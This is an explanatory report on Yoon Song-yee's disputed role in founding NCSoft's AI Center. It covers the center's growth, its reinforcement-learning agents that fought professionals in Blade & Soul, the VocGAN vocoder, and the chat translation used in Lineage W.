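# Yoon Song-yee and the NCSoft AI Center: its founding, research and results

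## What was the NCSoft AI Center, and what part did Yoon Song-yee play in founding it?

The NCSoft AI Center was the unit of NCSoft, a South Korean maker of online games, that researched artificial intelligence for games, speech and images. It grew out of a small group that began work in 2011. A sister unit, the Natural Language Processing Center (NLP Center), worked on software that analyses, translates, summarises or writes human language. NCSoft merged the two centres with a third unit in 2023, and in February 2025 it moved its AI research into a subsidiary, NC AI.

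Yoon Song-yee was NCSoft's chief strategy officer for most of this period, and several institutions credit her with a large part in founding the centres. Other accounts credit Kim Taek-jin, her husband and the company's founder and chief executive.

### The company and its strategy chief

Kim founded NCSoft, now called NC, in 1997. *엔씨소프트 AI Research 분야 공개 채용* (2017), an open call for AI researchers that the company sent to university careers offices, lists Lineage, Lineage II, Aion, Guild Wars and Blade & Soul as its main games. These are massively multiplayer online role-playing games, or MMORPGs, in which thousands of players share one world that keeps running when any of them logs off. Each player controls a character who fights, trades and joins alliances. These games need monsters and townspeople that no human controls, and their players need to talk to one another, sometimes across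 languages, so game-playing AI and language software both have obvious uses in them.

Yoon, who writes her name Songyee Yoon in English, had trained in fields close to AI before she came to the company. *School of Engineering welcomes Songyee Yoon PhD ’00 as visiting innovation scholar*, published by MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, traces her career. She took a first degree in electrical and electronics engineering at KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, then earned a doctorate at MIT in 2000 in computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical models. After working at the consultancy McKinsey, she became a vice president at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, where she used AI to build a platform that tailored data services to individual customers. She joined NCSoft in 2008.

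So by 2011 NCSoft had a senior executive who had already put AI into a commercial product. That makes it plausible that she helped start the lab, but it is not evidence that she did. Her later duties make it seem less likely. When NCSoft promoted Yoon to president in January 2015, *Yoon Song-yee named NCsoft president* (Park, 2015) described her responsibilities as global strategy and the management of NC West Holdings, the American affiliate. Market insiders credited her with helping to launch important games. Yoon kept the strategy post until January 2024.

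### When the research began

Accounts of the start disagree about the group's name and the year. The Korea Times (2019) gave the most exact date, reporting that NCSoft launched an AI task force in February 2011. Bu also wrote of an "AI Task Force" in 2011 in the January 2020 article *NC Employees Reading Books with AI in the Restroom*. In *Introducing NC’s Technology Blog, 'NC Research'* (2023), NCSoft said that in 2011 it had become the first games company in South Korea to establish an "AI Center". A February 2023 report from the Korean news site inews24, which mendicott (2023) reposted in machine translation, called the 2011 group an "AI R&D" organisation.

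The task force is the most likely of these. NCSoft's staff were working in an "AI Lab" in 2014, and the company had an AI Center by March 2018. A centre that existed in 2011 would have had to shrink into a lab and then become a centre again, and nobody reports that. The company's publicists more probably called the early group by its successor's name.

The claim to be first has also widened. In its 2023 announcement, NCSoft compared itself only with other Korean games companies. The Asia Business Daily's *For More Fun Games, 300 People Deployed for AI Research* (2023) called the center the first AI research organisation in the gaming industry, without specifying a country. The Korea Communications Agency, KCA (2026), described it as the first dedicated AI organisation at any Korean company. The claim limited to Korean games companies is the safest to repeat.

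The Asia Business Daily's *NC AI Research Team Started with Four Members* says that NCSoft set up its AI research organisation in 2014 with four people. The article is a July 2025 interview with Lee Yeonsu, a language-processing specialist who became the first chief executive of NC AI. It says Lee joined the company's "AI Lab" in August 2014, but doesn't explain what had happened to the group that started in 2011. The four may have been only the language researchers, since language work became a separate team the following year. If they were the whole lab, the task force had produced hardly any permanent staff in three years.

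Lee's start date has been confused in the same way. The Asia Business Daily's October 2025 profile, *Led AI research and development at NCSoft for 14 years*, credits Lee with leading the company's AI research for 14 years. That would mean starting in 2011, three years before Lee joined. In the interview, Lee gave 14 years as the length of the company's research as a whole, and the writer seems to have mistaken this for Lee's own tenure.

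### From a lab to 300 people

Language was the first field to split off. *Korea's game companies ramp up efforts to use AI in production process*, a June 2023 Maeil Business article carried by Daum News, dates a natural language processing (NLP) team within the AI Lab to 2015. Lee Yeonsu, who had studied computer science at Korea University up to the doctorate, became head of an NLP Lab in January 2016. She told The Asia Business Daily that she recruited by visiting university laboratories every semester to learn who was about to graduate, then going back just before graduation. Her group also ran four or five joint projects with universities each year, and she treated the students on them as future colleagues.

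By October 2017, the research had apparently spread to six fields. In its recruitment letter that month, NCSOFT sought people in machine learning, game AI, speech, natural language processing, data mining and computer vision (software that interprets images). It preferred applicants with a master's degree or a doctorate.

NCSoft presented the organisation to the press in March 2018 in Pangyo, the technology district south of Seoul where it has its research and development centre. According to a Yonhap news agency report carried by Aju Daily, the AI Center and the NLP Center together had about 100 engineers and worked with 12 university laboratories, including groups at Seoul National University and KAIST. Lee Jae-jun headed the AI Center and Jang Jung-seon headed the NLP Center.

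ETNews' *NCSOFT's AI Technologies Get Under Way* (2018) described the units within NCSoft's AI Center and NLP Center. In the AI Center, a Game AI Lab worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with numerical rewards for good outcomes. A Speech Lab worked on recognising speech and emotion and on converting text to speech. The image research group was still only a task force. The NLP Center had one lab for language, which covered question answering, summaries and story writing, and another for extracting knowledge from text and data logs and drawing inferences from it.

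By July 2019 the image group had become the center's fifth full lab, and The Korea Times put the number of AI engineers at about 150. Bu reported the same five labs and headcount in January 2020. Two months later Lee, in *AI·Visual R&D Investment Expansion*, pointed out that only one of the five, the Game AI Lab, dealt directly with games. The other four worked on speech, images, language and knowledge, which are as useful to a broadcaster or a bank as to a games company. Lee took this as a sign of the direction NCSoft wanted to take. In 2018 the company had spent €215 million on research and development of every kind, including graphics and sound. This was 16 per cent of its sales, the second-highest share among the 24 Korean companies in a ranking of the world's top 1,000 research spenders.

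In 2022 NCSoft appointed a chief research officer, Lee Jae-hee, to head its whole AI organisation. Lee was a professor at Seoul National University who specialised in computer graphics, animation and deep learning. In the spring of 2023 the company merged the AI Center, the NLP Center and an Applied AI Lab into one body called "NC AI R&D". The Asia Business Daily put its staff in April at 300, double the 2019 figure.

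The count of 300 is uncertain, because inews24 had reported around 200 specialists only two months earlier, and NCSoft is unlikely to have hired 100 researchers in that time. The lower figure covered the two older centres, while the higher one may include the Applied AI Lab and staff who were not researchers. The published figures show only that the headcount grew from about 100 in 2018 to between 200 and 300 in 2023.

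### Who founded it

The evidence for Yoon's part in founding the AI Center comes mostly from short biographies of the kind universities and conference organisers publish. MIT EECS's *Songyee Yoon, Chief Strategy Officer and President of NCSOFT* calls her "instrumental" in founding both the AI Center and the NLP Center. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Dr. Songyee Yoon* uses the same word about the AI Center. MIT EECS's notice of her appointment as a visiting scholar for 2023–24 refers instead to a "pivotal role". The World Economic Forum's *Songyee Yoon* makes the broadest claim, crediting her with guiding the whole company through an "AI transformation" and with its growth from 350 employees to 5,000.

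The agreement among several institutions is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because host organisations commonly take such biographies from the person concerned, and the repeated wording suggests a common source. MIT EECS noted that it had adapted its biography from another institute's website. MIT is also not independent of Yoon, who is a member of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing body.

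The MIT biography also wrongly describes Yoon as "instrumental" in the establishment of NCSoft itself. The company was founded in 1997, when she was 21, and she joined it eleven years later. The biography uses the word loosely, and it gives no details of her role in founding the AI Center, such as a proposal she wrote, a budget she secured or a researcher she hired.

According to her MIT EECS biography, Yoon had "recently" helped to found the two centres. The page describes her as active from 2021, so "recently" fits NCSoft's conversion of its labs into centres, some time between 2016 and 2018, much better than the task force of 2011. If the biography is referring to that conversion, Yoon could deserve credit for the centres without having started the research.

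There is better evidence for Kim's role, though it too comes largely from an interested party. According to the Yonhap report that Aju Daily carried, Kim designated AI as a new growth engine in 2011, and both centres were under his direct control. The reporter was covering a company press event, where one would expect the chief executive to get the credit. Still, the reporting line is a concrete fact about the organisation, and The Korea Times repeated it in July 2019. If Yoon had been running the labs day to day, NCSoft could easily have placed them under her as chief strategy officer, but it placed them under Kim. This is strong evidence that Kim controlled the research in 2018 and 2019, but weaker evidence that it was his idea in 2011.

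One newspaper credits Kim and Yoon jointly. Lee Jae-lim of the Korea JoongAng Daily wrote in *AI technology bringing game characters to life*, an October 2023 article on Daum News, that the couple had long been interested in combining AI with games and had formed an AI lab in 2011. Lee gave no source. She may have been summarizing what the company told her, or making a reasonable guess because NCSoft's chief executive and strategy chief were husband and wife.

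The guess would be reasonable given how NCSoft was run. The Korea Times (2024) described it as traditionally a family business, with members of the Kim family in key posts. Kim's younger brother was chief publishing officer until January 2024, when he and Yoon both stepped down. In such a company, a strategy chief can press for a new research group at home as well as at work, and the decision will still formally be the chief executive's. The press reports about Kim and the biographies of Yoon could therefore both be accurate.

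The accounts that name Kim or Yoon all date from 2018 or later, at least seven years after the task force began. A Korean news report or company notice from 2011 to 2016 naming the person who proposed it would settle the question, but none has surfaced, although much of the Korean press from those years is hard to search. Kim's role as a decision-maker is better documented than Yoon's. Yoon very probably helped build up the centres, but the evidence is too weak to call her their founder, and even her biographers at MIT did not use that word. Lee Jae-jun, Jang Jung-seon and later Lee Yeonsu, not Kim or Yoon, directed the research and ran the centres and the labs inside them.

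## How did the lab's game-playing AI work, and how good was it?

The AI Center's best-documented work on games is a set of programs, called agents, that fought professional players one-on-one in Blade & Soul, NCSoft's martial-arts MMORPG. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) explains how the team built the agents and reports that they won 62 per cent of their games against five professionals. This was a strong result for its time, but it comes from only 34 games, and one of the three agents had more than half of the wins.

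### Why a fighting game is hard

In a Blade & Soul arena battle, two players have three minutes to reduce each other's health to zero. A character has 44 skills for dealing damage, disabling the opponent, resisting being disabled, escaping or dashing. On average, eight are available at any moment. The player also picks one of nine movements (eight directions or standing still) and one of two ways to face. Oh and colleagues multiplied these numbers to get an average of 144 options per decision. They counted ten decisions a second and about 1,200 in an average fight.

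A player's options depend on earlier moves, because skills take time to recharge and draw on a limited stock of points, and some are available only briefly after another skill. Both players act at once, so neither knows what the other will do. A player who tries to disable an opponent just as the opponent uses a resisting skill loses the exchange, much as paper loses to scissors. A good opponent would soon beat an agent that always responded to the same situation in the same way.

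According to NCSoft, a Blade & Soul agent must choose an action within 0.1 seconds, while a Go program has time to calculate between turns (Baek, 2018, *ncsoft dives deep into ai technology*). Other researchers had used search, which tries out many possible continuations before each move, in a simple fighting game designed for research. But Oh and colleagues thought search would be hard to run fast enough on a heavy commercial game engine.

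The company has also made a bolder comparison with Go. In October 2024, Asia Economy's *AI Character That Analyzes User Behavior to Change Strategy* put the complexity of Blade & Soul's actions at 10 to the power of 1,800, against 10 to the power of 170 for Go. The Go figure is the number of possible board positions, while the Blade & Soul figure comes from multiplying the choices over a whole fight. Most of those fights would differ only by a step to the left or right, so the size of the number is a poor guide to the difficulty.

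### What the agents received and chose

Every tenth of a second, each agent received a list of numbers instead of a picture of the screen. The list included health and skill points, the distance to the opponent and to the arena wall, the time left, the recharge time of all 44 skills, and whether the character was stunned, in mid-air or on the ground. A human player has access to the same information but must judge by eye the distances that the agent received as exact values.

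The numbers went into a neural network with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information forward from earlier in the fight. Two of the network's four outputs were policies, which give each action a probability. One policy covered skills, and the other covered movement and facing. The remaining two outputs estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring. Before the agent picked a skill, the program set the probability of every unavailable skill to zero. The agent then chose its action at random according to the probabilities, which kept it from becoming predictable.

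Training used an actor-critic method, in which the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is the estimate of future reward. Training made an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate for that situation, and less likely if it turned out worse.

The fights came from copies of the agent that were slightly out of date by the time the central learner studied them. To correct for this, the learner weighted each action by the ratio

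$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

where π is the current policy's probability of taking action a in situation x, and μ is the probability under the older copy that actually played. If the current policy is twice as likely to take the action, the action counts double. The method caps the ratio so that a few unusual actions can't dominate the learning, and a second term in the update makes up for what the cap removes.

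### The reward in one short fight

Oh and colleagues gave the agent a reward at every step t, made up of two parts:

$$r_t = r_t^{WIN} + r_t^{HP}$$

The first part is +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, paid at the end of the fight. The second part follows the health of the agent (ag) and its opponent (op), each on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$r_t^{HP} = (HP_t^{ag} - HP_{t-1}^{ag}) - (HP_t^{op} - HP_{t-1}^{op})$$

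Suppose a fight lasts 20 seconds, or 200 steps. Five seconds in, the agent hits the opponent and cuts its health from 10 to 7, for a reward of 3. At ten seconds the opponent hits back and cuts the agent's health from 10 to 6, for a reward of −4. At 20 seconds the agent takes the opponent's last 7 points and wins, for a reward of 7 + 10 = 17. The rewards add up to 16, which is 10 for the win plus 6 for the agent's remaining health.

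Training also discounted later rewards, multiplying each by 0.995 for every step of delay. At the start of this fight, the 10 points for winning are therefore worth 3.7, and the whole fight is worth about 6 points instead of 16. In a fight that runs the full three minutes, the bonus for winning is worth about 0.001 points at the start, so early in a long fight the agents learned almost entirely from changes in the fighters' health.

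Small changes to the reward produced three fighting styles. The aggressive agent lost 0.008 points per step and the balanced agent 0.004, which pushed them to finish quickly. Both also lost points for keeping their distance, and this penalty was ten times larger for the aggressive agent. The defensive agent had neither penalty, but its reward weighted its own health and its opponent's 6 to 4.

Leaving distance aside, the same 20-second win would be worth 14.4 points to the aggressive agent and 15.2 to the balanced one. If the 6-to-4 ratio means weights of 1.2 and 0.8, the defensive agent would get 13.2, because it took a heavy blow during the fight. The agents fought in the intended styles, with fights lasting 67 seconds on average for the aggressive agent, 92 for the balanced one and 179.9 for the defensive one. The limit was 180 seconds, so the defensive agent's fights nearly always ran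 out of time.

### Skipping data

Oh and colleagues sped up the learning by removing data from moments when a fighter had no choice but to do nothing. This happens often, because fighters get stunned and their skills take time to recharge. Such moments don't help an agent learn when to hold back on purpose.

The researchers measured the benefit of removing forced pauses by testing agents against the game's built-in AI, which played about as well as the top 20 per cent of players. Without the pauses, an agent reached an 80 per cent win rate after 70,000 training steps, compared with 170,000 with them.

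Movement needed a different fix because a tenth of a second of walking hardly changes a character's position. An untrained agent choosing at random among nine movements every tenth of a second would keep up the same one for a full second about once in 390 million attempts, so it would almost never discover what walking across the arena achieves. The team made each movement last ten steps, or one second, while the agent still chose skills every tenth of a second. The agent then learned to approach and retreat, whereas its movement stayed random without the change. The evidence for this is weaker, since the team measured how quickly the agent's movement choices became consistent and gave no win rates.

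*For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) tested a related idea in Street Fighter II, letting agents learn how long to hold each action. The agents mostly learned to repeat one combination move. They had trained and fought only against the game's built-in characters, and the researchers thought stronger opponents might lead to more interesting behaviour.

### Training against three styles

NCSoft had run into the same problem with built-in opponents. Lee Kyung-jong, who headed one of its research centres in 2024, told Asia Economy that an early agent learned to beat rule-based AI but "could not respond at all" to humans, who fought differently.

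The usual remedy is self-play, in which an agent trains against saved copies of itself, but those copies may all fight alike. Oh and colleagues therefore trained agents in the three styles at the same time and put their saved copies into one shared pool, so that each agent met opponents of every style. At first, 80 per cent of the opponents came from the newest copies, which helped the agents adapt quickly. That share fell to 10 per cent as training went on, so that the agents did not forget how to beat older opponents.

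Two experiments tested the idea. In the first, each of the three agents played 1,000 games against an agent trained by ordinary self-play, and their win rates ranged from 59.5 to 63.8 per cent. That comparison changed both the rewards and the opponents, so it can't show which change helped.

In the second, more informative experiment, the team trained the three styles again, either with a shared pool or with a separate pool for each style, and tested them against opponents they had not met. Sharing the pool raised the defensive agent's win rate from 56.5 to 75.3 per cent and the balanced agent's from 72.1 to 79.6. It made no real difference for the aggressive agent (64.7 against 64.8). Oh and colleagues think this is because anyone under constant attack has to fight back, so an aggressive agent faces much the same kind of fight against any opponent.

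The final agents trained for two weeks, with 100 copies of the game running for each style. Oh and colleagues equated this with four years of play, roughly what 100 games running at normal speed would produce in that time. The team could not run the game thousands of times faster, so the savings from skipping data were valuable.

### The matches against professionals

NCSoft invited two world champions to play the agents in a pre-test: Son Yuntae, who won in 2017, and Kim Shingyeom, who won in 2015 and 2016. Then, on 15 September 2018, the agents played three professionals in "blind matches" at the game's world championship in Seoul. The table gives the agents' wins first.

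| Opponent | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-test, first professional | 5–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 | 8–4 |
| Pre-test, second professional | 4–0 | 2–4 | 4–1 | 10–5 |
| Choi Sung-jin (South Korea) | 2–0 | – | – | 2–0 |
| Nicholas Parkinson (Britain) | – | 1–2 | – | 1–2 |
| Haoran Shen (China) | – | – | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 | 21–13 |

Oh and colleagues' results for each style show that the balanced agent suffered one of the AI's two championship defeats, 2–1. Baek's newspaper report, which is less reliable, attributed both defeats to a defensive AI.

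The agents won 21 of 34 games, or 62 per cent, across the pre-test and the 2018 world championship. They won 18 of the 27 pre-test games, or 67 per cent, but only three of the seven championship games, as NCSoft's own speakers, Chung and Rho, acknowledged in *Reinforcement Learning in Action* at a later developers' conference. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly gives 62 per cent as the win rate at the championship.

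Thirty-four games are too few to establish that the agents were better than the professionals. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true win rates that fit the score reasonably well, runs from about 45 to 76 per cent. If the two sides were evenly matched, the agents would do at least this well about 11 per cent of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because two people played 27 of the games and could play as many as they liked against each style.

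The aggressive agent's 11–1 record is much harder to attribute to luck, and even a cautious estimate puts its true win rate above 60 per cent. The other two agents together won 10 and lost 12. The difference was partly due to stamina. In interviews after the pre-test, the team learned that human players often need short breaks during a fight, which the aggressive agent never gave them.

NCSoft tried to make the contest fair. It delayed the agents' actions by an average of 230 milliseconds, which it said was the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides played the Destroyer, a close-fighting character class, with identical skills. The contest therefore did not test the agents on the game's other ten classes, or in fights between different classes.

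A delay can also change what an agent learns. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a test environment based on a simple fighting game, an agent trained without a delay scored well against random play but was brittle. An agent trained with a delay did worse against random play but beat a motionless opponent almost every time. Oh and colleagues describe their delay as a condition of the matches and do not say whether their agents had also trained with it.

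### From the arena to Lineage

Paying customers were already fighting NCSoft's AI before the championship. ETNews reported that by March 2018, Blade & Soul players could fight it in a part of the game called Infinite Tower. The company later went further with an event called Mirror War in Lineage, its oldest game.

Asia Economy's *For More Fun Games, 300 People Deployed for AI Research... NC* (2023) describes the event as an invasion in which AI enemies enter a server and take over its dungeons, and the players have to drive them out. The newspaper's 2024 article describes a fight for the second floor of a prison. According to the inews24 report that mendicott reposted, dozens of AI clans took part. The report adds that if a player tried to lure an AI fighter into a duel, the fighter would recognize the attempt and look for another target, and that the AI would retreat into a narrow room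 when facing a stronger enemy.

NCSoft trained these characters by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many agents learn at once and each one's success depends on what the others do. This is harder than training for a duel, because when a group wins, the training method must identify which members' actions helped. Li and colleagues found that in most such systems for games, the agents share information during training, but each then acts only on what it can observe. NCSoft has not said whether Mirror War worked this way.

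The Mirror War enemies probably did not learn during the event. Asia Economy wrote that they continuously learned by trial and error, and it made a similar claim about the Blade & Soul agents. But Oh and colleagues do not describe the Blade & Soul agents as learning continuously. Those agents learned in simulators, and during a match the LSTM only let an agent's choices depend on what had happened so far. The Mirror War enemies probably worked the same way.

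There is little evidence about Mirror War from outside the company. NCSoft lists a 2022 Game Developers Conference talk on two modes, "Rookies vs. Veterans" and "Lineage Clone Wars", which is very likely Mirror War under another English name. NCSoft describes them in its summary as the first multi-agent AI battles in the Lineage series, but gives no win rates or player numbers. CI Lab, a research group at the South Korean university GIST, announced that its former member Inseok Oh, a lead author of the Blade & Soul paper, would give the talk. The announcement confirms Oh's involvement but isn't evidence of how well the event worked. Asia Economy reported "positive feedback" from players but cited no survey or figures. NCSoft clearly put learning agents into a commercial game, but it is still unknown whether players enjoyed fighting them.

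### Animation

The company also used machine learning to animate characters. Studios usually record an actor wearing sensors, and need a new recording for each situation. In August 2020, Jang Jung-seon of the NLP Center told Buaeri, in *'AI Assistant' Helping NC Game Development... Zombie Motions Done in a Snap*, that AI could generate new movements from existing recordings. Jang gave the example of a zombie, which has no real-life counterpart to record.

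NCSoft's list of later research includes SAME, a 2023 method for transferring movement between characters with different skeletons, and a 2022 system that assembles imaginary animals from parts of others and uses reinforcement learning to control their bodies. Another project, GaitNet, simulated human walking with 304 muscle units. These are serious computer-graphics papers, but the only author the list identifies with NCSoft is Jehee Lee, evidently the company's chief research officer, Lee Jae-hee. They are better evidence of Lee's field of research than of tools in NCSoft's games. By 2026, however, NC AI had a working tool that searched large libraries for suitable animations, according to Inven Global's *AI for Games* (2026).

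### Game-playing AI in 2026

The Blade & Soul result is now dated. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, trained in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first score puts its true win rate against that player between about 68 and 79 per cent, a far more precise estimate than 34 games could give. Generals.io is a much simpler program than Blade & Soul, and the team's simulator runs at more than 40 million frames a second.

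AI can now also beat expert players at games with hidden information. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reported that a program called Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion 15–1, with four draws, at Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identities of their opponent's pieces.

The closest successor among fighting games is *Faynt* (2026), on Super Smash Bros. Melee. Researchers had already applied self-play to that game before NCSoft's paper. Faynt won all 126 games in a test across six of the game's stages, but its opponents were other programs and the agents played without a reaction delay, so the test doesn't show how well they would play against people under NCSoft's conditions.

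AI can now do much of the work that Oh's team did by hand. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), research agents based on language models developed a program that rivals top players at Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a strategy game. The program played on the public ladder, with a person pressing only the keys it named. Other researchers test general-purpose models not trained for a particular game. *GameWorld* (2026), for example, tests them on 170 tasks in 34 games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cautions that scores in this field depend partly on the software connecting the model to the game.

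For games companies, building an AI that wins has become easier than building one that's fun to play against. Sony's racing agent GT Sophy defeated four of the world's top drivers, and in 2023 Sony put it into Gran Turismo 7, where millions of people have raced against it. According to Inven Global, Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, told an industry audience in July 2026 that constantly facing a superhuman opponent isn't fun. To turn the agent into a product, Stone's team had to make it enjoyable to race against and make its behaviour adjustable.

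## What did its speech and language research produce?

The research produced a fast way of synthesising voices, a chat translator that NCSoft now uses in all its global games, and a series of Korean language models. The translator has been the most widely used, but NCSoft has not published accuracy figures for it. The speech work is easier to judge because the researchers ran listening tests.

Language matters to a games company because MMORPG players plan battles and divide rewards by typing to one another, and a player in Taiwan may be fighting beside someone in Korea who reads no Chinese. Game characters also need dialogue and voices. ETNews reported that the Speech Lab was working in 2018 on synthetic voices to suit each character.

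The NLP Center grew out of the earlier NLP Lab. In March 2018, Jang Jung-seon told reporters that one of its goals was an "AI friend" that would answer questions and offer information a user cared about, according to Aju Daily. The center's first attempt at one was PAIGE, a service that talked to users about baseball and supported the same team as they did. PAIGE had taken three years of research.

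Later research addressed what such a friend would have to know. FoCus, a 2022 dataset on NCSOFT's list of papers, contains conversations whose answers draw on both Wikipedia and personal details about the user. The products stayed narrower than the goal. In 박 (2026), *NC AI, 게임 등 콘텐츠 제작 넘어 제조·국방 AX 이끈다*, Kim Min-jae, NC AI's chief technology officer, told the journalist Park Jong-jin that the group's chatbots were for baseball, office staff and customer service.

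### Speech synthesis

Text-to-speech often works in two stages. The first turns text into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how strong a sound is at each frequency over time. The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as people hear them, with more detail at low frequencies. The second stage, the vocoder, turns the chart into a waveform, the list of numbers that a loudspeaker plays as sound. The vocoder has to fill in a lot of detail, because the chart leaves out the exact timing of the vibrations and each second of sound needs thousands of numbers.

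*VocGAN* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presented a vocoder built as a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator learns to produce waveforms that other networks, the discriminators, will classify as real recordings, while the discriminators learn to tell generated waveforms from real ones.

VocGAN's generator stretches the spectrogram in six steps, fourfold in each of the first two and twofold in each of the other four, so each column becomes 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256 audio samples. Along the way, the generator also outputs waveforms at a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the full resolution. Each of the five waveforms has its own discriminator. The lower-resolution waveforms carry only low frequencies, including the basic pitch of the voice, while the full-resolution one adds fine detail such as the hiss of an "s".

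An earlier vocoder, MelGAN, also checked its output at several resolutions, but it made the coarse versions by downsampling the finished waveform. VocGAN takes them from the generator's intermediate layers, so training can correct those layers.

A discriminator that judges only whether a clip sounds real would accept natural speech at the wrong pitch. Yang and colleagues therefore used a joint conditional and unconditional objective, in which each discriminator gives two scores. The unconditional score is for the waveform alone, and the conditional score is for the waveform together with the spectrogram it should match. At each resolution, the generator tries to reduce the average, over the training examples, of

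$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-u)^2 + (1-c)^2\right]$$

where u is the unconditional score, c is the conditional score, and 1 is the target for real speech. Suppose a clip gets 0.9 for sounding real but only 0.2 for matching its spectrogram. The penalty is ½ × (0.01 + 0.64) = 0.325, nearly all of it for the mismatch.

The team tested the two ideas by adding them to MelGAN, separately and together, and measuring speech quality with PESQ, an automatic estimate on which a perfect copy scored 4.5. On Korean recordings, MelGAN scored 2.51. The multi-resolution design alone raised this to 2.66 and the joint objective alone to 2.93. Together they raised it to 3.37, a larger gain than their separate gains combined. The finished VocGAN, which also compared real and generated spectrograms directly, reached 3.48.

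Fourteen people then rated 20 Korean clips from each vocoder on a scale from 1 to 5. The times below are 60 seconds divided by the speeds that Yang and colleagues measured. VocGAN ran 416.7 times faster than real time on a GTX 1080Ti graphics processor and 3.24 times faster on one CPU core.

| | Listening score | One minute of speech, GTX 1080Ti | One minute of speech, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelGAN | 3.90 ± 0.09 | 0.10 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
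| Parallel WaveGAN | 4.10 ± 0.09 | 0.48 seconds | 128 seconds |
| VocGAN | 4.20 ± 0.08 | 0.14 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
| Human recording | 4.72 ± 0.05 | – | – |

VocGAN clearly sounded better than MelGAN, closing over a third of the gap between MelGAN and the human recordings with little loss of speed. Its lead over Parallel WaveGAN, another recent vocoder, is less certain because the margins of error overlap. VocGAN's stronger advantage over Parallel WaveGAN is speed. Without a graphics processor, Parallel WaveGAN needs more than two minutes to produce one minute of speech, which is too slow for conversation.

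The test covered only the second stage of text-to-speech. The spectrograms came from recordings of one Korean woman, so the listeners never heard mistakes a program might make in turning text into a spectrogram. The times also exclude that step.

Games also need voices that convey emotion. In another 2020 paper on the company's list, researchers transferred one speaker's emotional delivery to the voice of a second, who had recorded only neutral speech. That December, the Speech AI Lab announced a synthetic sports commentator with adjustable emotion and a range of exclamations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Like a Sports Caster" NC Unveils Broadcast-style Voice Synthesis Technology*.

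The lab also worked on automatically checking that an actor has read the right line in a dramatic recording. Exaggerated acting lowers a speech recogniser's confidence scores for every sound but barely changes which sounds it ranks as most likely, so the researchers used the rankings.

NCSoft's own staff were among the first to hear its synthetic speech. In January 2020 Bu described restrooms at the Pangyo research centre that played a synthetic version of the novelist Kim Young-ha's voice, reading from his book *The Reason for Travel*. The Speech Lab had built the voice from ten minutes of his recordings. The voices of two Blade & Soul characters, Jeong Ha-do and Jin Seo-yeon, read other books. Bu wrote that the lab's synthetic speech was hard to tell from a human's, but cited no test. In the VocGAN listening test later that year, listeners still rated human recordings half a point higher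 than synthetic speech.

### Baseball news

In Pro Baseball H3, the player owns and manages a team and learns its results from sports news. Buaeri reported in August 2020, before the game's release, that AI wrote almost all of its text, which developers had previously written by hand. The game was out by April 2021 and had in-season reports, a service called "H3 News" and AI-edited highlights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NC's 'Pro Baseball H3' Success... Will It Escape Lineage Dependence?*.

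NCSoft has not explained how the game's writing software worked. The best clue is a weather service it began with the Yonhap news agency in April 2020. Bu's *NCSoft to Provide AI-Generated Weather Articles* reported that the AI had learned from three years of weather articles and wrote new ones three times a day, composing every sentence itself. The simpler method, slotting figures into ready-made sentences, is safe but repetitive.

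A program that composes text freely can get facts wrong. The company's researchers worked on this problem with HaRiM+, a 2022 method for estimating the risk that a summary contains claims its source does not support. No error rate was published with the baseball news or the weather service, so their reliability is unknown.

### Translating chat in Lineage W

The idea of translating players' chat came from NCSoft's Localization Division, which adapts its games for foreign markets. The division took the idea to the NLP Center's Language AI Lab, and research began in 2019, according to NCSOFT's *NCMT* (2023), named after the translation engine. NCSoft added the engine to PURPLE, its platform for playing its games across devices, in 2021. Kang reported in *NC, First Domestic Game Company to Develop Real-Time AI Translation Engine* that it first handled Korean and English, with Chinese added for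 players in Taiwan and Japanese for players in Japan. It then became the basis of chat in Lineage W, which puts players from different countries on the same server.

Ordinary translation software handles players' chat poorly. Korean players shorten "thank you" to two consonants, and some young Taiwanese players type phonetic symbols instead of Chinese characters. NCSoft's software searched chat for new slang, the localisation staff translated it, and the lab added the translations to the training data. Each new language needed several million to tens of millions of words.

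NCSoft gave the example of a Korean message containing a word for a rolling tear, a short form of "world chat window" and three consonants standing for "sorry". The engine translated the tear as a sad-face symbol and the rest as "There's a notice on world chat tab! Sorry I'm late." A literal translation would have lost most of the meaning. But the company chose the example, and it doesn't show how often the engine gets such messages wrong.

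Lee Yeonsu, by then chief executive of NC AI, told The Asia Business Daily in October 2025 that the live chat system had to serve a million users at once, but she did not say how many people actually used it. She said her team built it in six months and later cut its running cost nearly in half by streamlining the model. The six months must refer to the chat service, since the underlying engine had taken two years. The service had run for four years, and by 2026 translation was NC AI's most widely used technology, according to Kim Min-jae.

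### Filtering spam and abuse

Game servers that mix many nationalities also attract advertising and insults. Asia Economy reported in 2023 that NCSoft's spam filter checks chat in games including Lineage 2M and Lineage W for advertising patterns in 13 languages. The company has not said how the filter recognises those patterns or how often it blocks legitimate messages.

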